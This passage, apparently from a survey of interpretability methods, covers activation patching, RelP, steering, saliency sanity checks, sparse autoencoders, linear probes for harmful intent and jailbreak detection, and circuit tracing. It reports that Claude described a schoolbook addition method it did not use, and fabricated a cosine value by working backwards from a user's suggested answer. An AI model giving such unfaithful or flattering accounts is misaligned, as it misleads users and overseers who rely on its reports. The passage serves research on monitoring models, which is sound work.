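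Gradients describe the effects of small changes, while activation patching makes a large change to one internal part of a model and records the result. The investigator runs the model on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on a second input, replaces the same activation with the saved value and lets the calculation continue.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, define the effect of a part n as

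c(n) = average of [ L(original run with n copied from the patch run) − L(original run) ]

where L is whatever measure of the output the investigator cares about, and the average covers many pairs of inputs.

In the original run, the applicant has a repaid loan, no steady income and a postcode outside the group (inputs 0, 1, 0). Both h1 and h2 are 0, and the lender refuses the loan. The patch run uses an approved applicant from inside the group (inputs 1, 1, 1), for whom h1 and h2 are both 1. Copying h1 from the patch run into the original run changes the output from 0 to 1, an approval, while copying h2 leaves the output at 0. The test distinguishes a value the model uses, h1, from one it only stores, h2, which neither the eight decisions nor inspecting the hidden layer could do.

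Researchers often test these methods on a task called indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". A second prompt swaps the two names but is otherwise identical. The measure L is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. If copying one activation from the second prompt into the first moves the answer towards "Ben", that activation helps determine which name the model gives as the recipient.

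Patching gives direct evidence of cause because the investigator changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. But the evidence only applies to the inputs tested, and backup parts can mislead. Suppose the loan model had a unit h3 that duplicated h1, and the output were the larger of the two. Copying h1 from a refused run into an approved run would not change the approval, because h3 would still be 1. An investigator who patched one unit at a time in this direction would conclude that neither unit mattered. Patching from an approved run into a refused one would show that either unit alone is enough for approval.

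The result also shows only that h1 determines the outcome, not what h1 detects. The investigator needs further tests on different inputs to learn that h1 checks for income and a repaid loan together.

### Attribution patching and RelP

Activation patching needs a separate run for each part. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens has 3,200 combinations of layer and position, so testing them all takes 3,200 runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching, a shortcut that Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates every effect from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

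estimated effect = (n in the patch run − n in the original run) × gradient at n in the original run

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate from the old value to the new one. In the loan model, let s = x1 + x2 − 1 be the input to the ReLU. When an applicant with neither fact is replaced by one with both, s rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient at s = −1 is 0, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 × 0 = 0. In the opposite direction, it estimates −2, twice the true effect of −1.

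RelP keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a score at the output and passes it backward, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. Its rules are designed to keep the total score the same from layer to layer.

RelP's rule for smooth activation functions shows how it differs from a gradient. Many language models use SiLU, which multiplies a number z by σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At z = −1, σ(z) is about 0.269 and the output is about −0.269. The gradient is only about 0.072, because changing z also changes σ(z), and the two effects partly cancel. RelP treats σ(z) as a constant, so its coefficient is about 0.269, and multiplying this by z gives exactly the output. It also treats the spread as a constant in layer normalisation, the step that divides activations by their spread. For a ReLU, the rule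 gives the same number as the gradient, so RelP would repeat the error in the loan model.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with full activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means none.

| Model and part | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
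| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP blocks process each position separately. RelP matched activation patching more closely than the older shortcut did in every comparison except attention in GPT-2 Small. The improvement was very large for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, but RelP agreed least with activation patching in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

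In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, groups of internal features found with RelP reproduced a small model's behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients, which needed 10 steps. Both experiments used matched pairs of prompts and measured a single next word. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave longer free text and cases without a matched prompt to future work. The right propagation rules also depend on the model's design, so RelP takes more preparation than an ordinary gradient. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) later adapted RelP to score how much a language model relies on each field of an input in making a decision.

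### Steering vectors

Patching copies a value from one particular run. Steering adds a general direction to the activations. A common recipe is to run a model on examples that have some property, such as polite replies, and on similar examples that lack it. The investigator averages the activations in each group at one layer and subtracts:

v = average activation with the property − average activation without it

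While the model writes a reply, the investigator replaces each activation a at that layer with a + c × v, where v is the direction and c sets the strength. If the replies become more polite as c rises, and less polite when c is negative, the direction can influence politeness. Anyone can read the output because it is ordinary text, but producing it requires access to the model's activations. Auditors can use the same technique to look for behaviour that a model does not show in normal use.

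In the loan model, the average of (h1, h2) is (1, 1/2) for the two possible applicants who are approved and (0, 1/2) for the six who are refused. The steering vector is the difference, (1, 0), and adding it to any refused applicant's (h1, h2) produces an approval.

The vector depends on the examples. If all the approved applicants in the sample lived outside the postcode group and all the refused ones lived inside it, the vector would be (1, −1). Adding it would still turn a refusal into an approval, but the −1 would have no effect, because the output ignores h2. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the postcode was part of the reason. Successful steering shows that the whole vector can change the behaviour, but some parts of it may contribute nothing.

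Steering can also push a model into states it never reaches on its own. Adding (1, 0) to the activations of an applicant who already has approval gives h1 = 2 and an output of 2, which no real applicant can produce. When strong steering makes a language model behave strangely, the behaviour may result from the unusual activations and may not reveal how the model works on normal inputs.

### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

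People tend to trust a saliency map that highlights the object they would look at themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They first replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer or block at a time from the output towards the input, redrawing the map after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A useful explanation should change in both tests.

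When the weights were made random, plain gradients changed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from gradients near the end of an image network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together. Both of these unchanged methods had produced attractive, sharply outlined pictures, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that they had also scored well on other measures of quality.

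The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized the weights in several blocks of an image network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When the comparison ignored the signs, the maps remained similar. A person looking only at which pixels were highlighted would probably have missed the change.

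The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. If a white digit is on a black background and the baseline is also black, every background pixel gets zero whatever the network has learned, so the map has the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, can produce very similar pictures without using a network.

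A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for any task that depends on what the network learned, such as finding a fault in it. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is suitable, because a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a check to run before using a method, not as a judgment of existing methods.

Later experiments gave similar results. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a bird remained visible in LRP maps after several blocks of weights were randomised, and a modified version of LRP removed much of the bird's outline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is more favourable. Every method it tested that does not modify gradients was sensitive to random weights, and for integrated gradients the rank correlation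 dropped close to zero after only the last layer was randomised. This agrees with what Adebayo and colleagues found when they kept the signs. Users of these maps should therefore show positive and negative values in different colours and compare the map with one from a randomised network.

### The limits of attributions that add up

A method can depend on the network's weights and still fail to answer the user's question. For example, applicants often want to know whether raising one input would help them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods are not guaranteed to answer this question better than guessing.

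The family consists of methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

Two models can receive the same attribution even though they respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. For example, models A and B each take a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and a real value of 1. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 4x up to x = 1/2 and 3 − 2x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Completeness requires the attribution to equal this total change, so it is 1 for both models. But increasing the input slightly above 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The user needs to know the effect of that increase, and the plain gradients at the real input show it, since they are 1 for model A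 and −2 for model B.

The same problem arises with the loan rules from the discussion of Shapley values. The rule that either fact is enough can be written as min(1, x1 + x2). At x1 = x2 = 1, integrated gradients gives each input 1/2 for this rule, for the averaging rule and for the loan model itself. The plain gradient for each input is 0 for the either-fact rule, 1/2 for the averaging rule and 1 for the loan model. These values correctly reflect how much a small loss of income would hurt the applicant under each rule.

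The theorem turns this into a statement about any way of reading the attributions. A user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds near the real input, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For the least favourable models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

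Flipping a coin gives 1/2 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof relies on the fact that a flexible model's behaviour far from the real input can vary freely. By changing that behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues could give a feature any attribution they liked without changing how the model responded near that input.

An attribution of zero therefore does not prove that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the trials' survival results. Their theorem shows that the values could not guarantee this conclusion, which may still be correct.

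The result concerns the worst case among all the models that a flexible class allows, so attributions may be more reliable for a particular trained network. It also assumes that inputs can vary continuously or take more than a few values. The attributions do recover the right answer for linear models. Even when the theorem applies, integrated gradients correctly divides the difference from the baseline, which is sometimes what the user wants.

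Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved features up and down by up to 10% of their range and measured how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

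Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly with inputs near the one in question. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output when one feature changes by up to 5%. Their formula for the chance of detecting it with n queries is 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ, which reaches 92% after five queries. They estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries when ten features change together. For this question, enough queries give an outsider a guarantee that integrated gradients cannot give someone with full access to the weights.

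Strongly correlated inputs pose a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, when two correlated inputs had equal effects, SHAP's ranking of them flipped close to half the time. An applicant might hear that income mattered more than savings, or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to the application.

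### A comparison in network security

In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) compared white-box and black-box attribution. They trained neural networks to recognise attacks in three datasets of network traffic, CICIDS-2017, RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 and NSL-KDD. Their white-box methods were integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. They took the black-box results, for SHAP and LIME, from their earlier paper.

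| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Remove the top-ranked features and see how far the detector's accuracy falls | Mixed; SHAP was best on CICIDS-2017, and white-box methods beat most black-box results on NSL-KDD |
| Sparsity | Count how many features have scores near zero | White-box methods ahead on two datasets |
| Stability | Compare the top features across three identical runs | Black-box methods ahead on two datasets when the ranking covered many cases |
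| Efficiency | Time the explanations | SHAP faster for a single case; integrated gradients and LRP fastest for many |
| Robustness | Try to hide a feature that the model depends on behind an irrelevant one | White-box methods ahead, except that LIME was similar on NSL-KDD |
| Completeness | Change the top features and see whether the predicted class changes | Mixed, depending on the dataset and type of attack |

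"Completeness" in this table means the percentage of cases in which changing the highest-ranked features changed the model's answer. It does not refer to whether the attributions add up.

Arreche and Abdallah conclude that white-box methods were slightly better overall and recommend them wherever the model is accessible. But the figures vary so much that method and dataset seem to matter more than type of access. Integrated gradients took between 0.4 and 5.3 seconds for 10,000 cases, while DeepLift took between 11 and 23 minutes. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, LRP scored at least 96% for completeness in every class, while DeepLift scored 0% in two of the three. On NSL-KDD, no white-box method scored above 46% in any class.

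Differences in the set-up make the overall ranking less reliable. Besides neural networks, the earlier paper explained several other types of model, including the one that gave SHAP its best descriptive accuracy on CICIDS-2017. It also changed the top five features in the completeness test, whereas the new paper changed only two because of memory limits, which probably put the white-box methods at a disadvantage. The two groups of methods are also not entirely separate, because the version of DeepLift that Arreche and Abdallah used comes from the SHAP software.

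A bad explanation can score well on several of the measures. An edge detector, for example, would be fast and get a perfect score for stability. Arreche and Abdallah consider white-box methods complete by nature because these methods calculate their scores directly from the network, and they attribute the low completeness scores mainly to the reduced test. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to doubt this, since calculating scores exactly from the weights does not guarantee that a high-ranking feature can change the answer. Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three white-box methods in a live security system yet, partly because an attacker could manipulate the explanations.

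## What do activations show about what a model represents?

Activation patching showed that h1 determines the lender's decision, but it didn't show what h1 detects. Researchers use other methods to find out what an activation represents. The table lists four of them, starting with the one whose output needs the least interpretation.

| Method | Preparation | What the user sees | What the user still has to work out |
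|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None, apart from access to activations and output weights | A grid of words, one for each layer and position | What else the activation contains |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of one concept | One score per text or token | Whether the score follows the concept or something that accompanies it |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Training a second network on a very large number of activations | A list of active features with strengths, labels and example texts | What each feature stands for and which ones matter |
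| Circuit tracing | Training a partial substitute for the whole model | A graph of features joined by arrows | What the features mean, how to group them, and whether the original model works the same way |

### The logit lens

A language model makes its prediction by multiplying its last activation by a table of weights. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the model then converts into a probability. The logit lens applies this last step to earlier layers. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. For layer ℓ,

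probabilities = softmax(W × aℓ)

where aℓ is the activation at that layer, W is the model's own output table, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, aℓ has 1,600 numbers and W covers 50,257 tokens.

The user sees a grid with a column for each token of the text and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the top-scoring next token at that point, coloured by its score. After "model with 175" in one text, GPT-2's top-scoring token was "million" early on and a comma by the last layer, although the correct word was "billion". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland".

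The grid is easy to read but also easy to overinterpret, because each cell shows only the best match among possible next tokens. In one test, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top match only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the earlier "plasma" to copy it, so a word's absence from the grid doesn't mean that the activations lack the information.

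In the simpler case of the loan model, applying the output weights to the hidden layer gives h1, the decision, so the lens would never show the postcode.

The logit lens also assumes that every layer represents information in the same format as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to find plausible predictions in BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one version of GPT-Neo, it gave nothing readable before layer 21. The tuned lens adds a small trained translation for each layer before applying the output table, and it produced sensible guesses at much earlier layers. However, the translation is trained to match the model's final output, so a good guess at an early layer may come partly from the translation.

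### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one concept that the investigator has chosen in advance. The investigator collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, saves the model's activations for both, and trains a formula to tell them apart:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers in the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means the probe classifies the property as present. The user sees only this score, which could stand for harmful intent or a negative film review.

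In the loan model, the formula h2 − 1/2 identifies the postcode group perfectly. It gives +1/2 for every applicant inside the group and −1/2 for everyone else. Probes for the other two facts do worse.

| Fact | Applicants the best probe classifies correctly | Can changing the fact change a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income (x1) | 6 of 8 | Yes |
| Repaid loan (x2) | 6 of 8 | Yes |
| Postcode group (x3) | 8 of 8 | No |

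The hidden layer combines income and the repaid loan into h1, which is 1 only when the applicant has both. For the other six applicants, h1 is 0. They may have either one or neither, so the best guess about income is "no", which is wrong for two of them. An investigator who ranked the facts by probe accuracy would put the only irrelevant fact first.

A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. To find out whether the model uses that information, the investigator needs an intervention such as activation patching.

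### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list of features

A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought of looking for. Reading the individual units of a network doesn't solve this problem, because most units respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that involves many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions without any labels. In its basic form, it calculates

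f = ReLU(E × a + e)

â = D × f + d

where a is the activation, f is a long list of feature strengths, and â is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to minimise

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of all feature strengths)

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalises the use of many features or strong ones. The investigator chooses λ, which sets the balance between them. The method keeps each feature's direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

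Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) exactly, either as 0.6 of A plus 0.8 of B or as C alone with a strength of 1. The penalty is 1.4λ for A and B together and λ for C, so training favours C. If the model had combined A and B, the SAE would describe the activation wrongly even though its reconstruction error was zero.

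Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this risk on artificial data whose true features they knew. According to the conference version, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. SAEs may do better or worse on real language models, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

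The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If only one feature is present and its true strength is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the strength the SAE gives it. This loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE gives the feature a strength of 0.9. Anthropic's interpretability team has described several newer designs that reduce this shrinkage. It also described a penalty that improved the balance between reconstruction error and number of active features but made the features significantly less interpretable. Lower reconstruction error alone therefore does not show that an SAE has become more useful to a reader.

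### What the labels leave out

Training gives each feature a number, not a name. On public sites such as Neuronpedia, a user can type in a sentence and see which features it activates. Each feature has a page of example texts with the activating words highlighted, and often a label that a language model wrote. The automatic labelling procedure works roughly like this:

1. Show a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly, some that activate it less, and some that don't activate it.
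2. Ask the model to describe what activates the feature.
3. Give the model new texts and ask it to estimate from the description how strongly each one activates the feature.
4. Score the label by the rank correlation between these estimates and the real values.

A label can fit the examples that activate a feature most strongly and fail on others, so the weaker examples matter. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that small activations often don't seem interpretable and that the features for an arbitrary sentence on Neuronpedia don't match a crisp explanation. A feature may also fail to activate on some examples that its label covers. If the SAE has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its general feature for American cities may not activate on those two, and a reader who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that a text about New York didn't mention an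 American city.

Average label scores can hide these problems. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features detect particular pairs of words, while a few unreadable features account for all of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, but most of what a user saw in practice would be unreadable. They recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to features that activate often.

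A correctly labelled feature may still not affect the output, as with h2 in the loan model. In Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. This suggests that users should check a feature's connections as well as the texts that activate it.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes

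In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features help detect prompts whose writers intend harm. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 from other sources. Some of the latter contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

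The detector built from a few SAE features coped worse with unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected it to cope better, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
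|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the original SAE | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by an SAE with extra training on chats | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| One SAE feature | Much worse; could not fit even the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |

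The loss of 0.048 means that a linear probe went from ranking about one pair in 1,000 wrongly on the original activations to about one in 20 after reconstruction. The SAE had discarded information from the activations that was useful for this task.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs or the concept caused the negative results. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features, even in a perfect SAE. The SAEs may also have missed relevant features, or included features for accidental patterns as readily as for harmful intent. After these and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

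The SAEs did help to find a fault in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team realised that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent results partly depended on the SAE's help in finding the fault.

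*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made a similar comparison on a wider range of datasets. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to standard methods gave no consistent gain. Simpler methods also found accidental patterns about as well as SAEs did. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

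### Replies and newer SAEs

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that critics have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong task. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on a known concept, such as harmful intent, but say they are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The question marks are a good example, since nobody would have trained a probe for them without already suspecting the problem. This distinction explains why a linear probe can be better at detecting a known concept while an SAE remains useful for discovery. But it doesn't show that SAEs are the best discovery tool, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar patterns with simpler methods.

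Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs steer language models. *AxBench* reported that simple baselines steer them better than SAEs do. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page about a satirical song on the dispute, mentions a reply whose title claims that SAEs can outperform those baselines.

Other work tries to make SAEs easier to use. An ordinary SAE lists the active features for every token, so a 500-token reply with 100 active features per token gives 50,000 entries, many of them about syntax or particular words. In the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE, so the same reply would have about 100 entries.

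In one chat, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features on this chat concerned arithmetic, digits and numbering systems. The turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the chat would want to know.

Averaging over a turn loses detail. Der and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well each list of features could identify a turn among ten, and the turn-averaged features scored 74%, compared with 95% for the ordinary ones. However, the judge preferred the turn-averaged features as complete descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. Which to use depends on whether the user wants to pick out an exact passage or understand its general character. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

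*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, although much of the information passes from layer to layer unchanged. The SAEs may therefore learn the same information several times, and replacing several layers at once can have effects that tests on single layers don't predict. The paper proposes the residualised SAE, which is designed to reduce this duplication.

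### Circuit tracing

An SAE lists the features at one layer but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing maps these connections for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP blocks with a network called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP blocks' outputs instead of reconstructing its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

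Replacing the MLP blocks in this way gives a "replacement model", which only partly imitates the original. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on easier text.

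To explain one output, they build an attribution graph in these steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the active transcoder features.
2. Calculate the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's versions, and add it back as "error nodes". The corrected replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Keep the attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions, as they were in the original run.
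4. Draw an arrow from each feature to the features and outputs that it affects directly. The size of the arrow is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.
5. Use an algorithm to remove the parts with little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

For a loan applicant with inputs 1, 1, 1, the arrow from h1 to the output has size 1 × 1 = 1. The arrow from h2 has size 1 × 0 = 0, so the algorithm would remove h2 from the graph. Unlike a list of active features, the arrows show which features the model uses and which it only stores.

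But the arrows describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original even when their outputs match. An intervention can expose such a difference. For example, the "smaller of x1 and x2" rule matches h1 for every real applicant, but setting both inputs to 1/2 makes h1 equal 0, while the rule gives 1/2. Researchers therefore check an attribution graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

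### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The answer alone can't show whether the model first identified the state or had memorised a link between the two cities.

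In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both lead to "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the two-step route works alongside a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by pushing groups of features below zero in the original model, or by replacing one group with another. They chose the groups and labels before measuring the effects.

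| Change in the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, the "name a capital" features hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The "name a capital" features weaken, and the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the "name a capital" features | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
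| Replace the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California test is the strongest evidence for the middle step because replacing Texas with California produced the specific wrong answer that the two-step explanation predicted. Suppressing almost any important feature could spoil an answer. Similar replacements with places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that those features fit the circuit less naturally.

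### When the model's own account differs

The model gave no explanation for "Austin" that could be compared with the graph, but Lindsey and colleagues could make that comparison for the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed several calculations running in parallel. One group of features estimated that the answer was near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it must end in 5, and together the groups produced 95.

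When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the original answer did not contain this procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody had described in words.

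The interventions mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. This is good evidence for separate calculations, though the graph doesn't predict every answer exactly.

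Another example involves a hint, which chains of thought often leave out. A user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8.

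An outsider could have discovered part of this by changing the user's suggested answer. When Lindsey and colleagues did so, the written calculation consistently ended at the suggested answer. Access to the activations also revealed how the hint produced the false number.

These cases may reflect a more general limit. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, summarises a July 2026 paper as finding that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic.

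### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in those cases, the graph omits much of the calculation. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7% on a normalised scale, with about 235 features per token. What the transcoder missed goes into error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

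In one example, a user used odd spelling and capital letters to disguise a request for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different kind of gap in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features active just after "(B)" in the question, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model appears to select the right option through attention, which the graph treats as fixed. Neuronpedia's *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* announced a version of circuit tracing that includes attention.

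An ordinary attribution graph doesn't show inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude invented an answer about a familiar person, an investigator would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read by leaving out more of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one made-up acronym to several sizes. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or removed parts.

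| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group the nodes by hand into the few boxes that appear in published diagrams. Grouping also partly compensates for features that are often narrower than the concept a reader cares about. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during", but no feature was active for all twelve. Their group labelled "Michael Jordan" also includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

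A feature's label can be wrong even for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues initially concluded from example texts that one feature represented sums ending in 5. They then tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that it responded specifically to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The original label would have wrongly covered sums such as 17 + 28. Researchers cannot test every relevant input for a feature that seems to represent refusal or deception.

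The interventions are less precise than the graphs they test. Researchers usually change several features at once and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. A successful intervention can therefore confirm the main steps of an explanation without confirming every connection in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with these methods is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

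## Can internal states be put into plain language without losing accuracy?

With SAE features and attribution graphs, a person still has to work out what each feature means. A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Anyone can read these descriptions, but a language model can write fluent sentences whether or not they are true, so the hard part becomes checking that the descriptions are accurate.

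### Activation oracles

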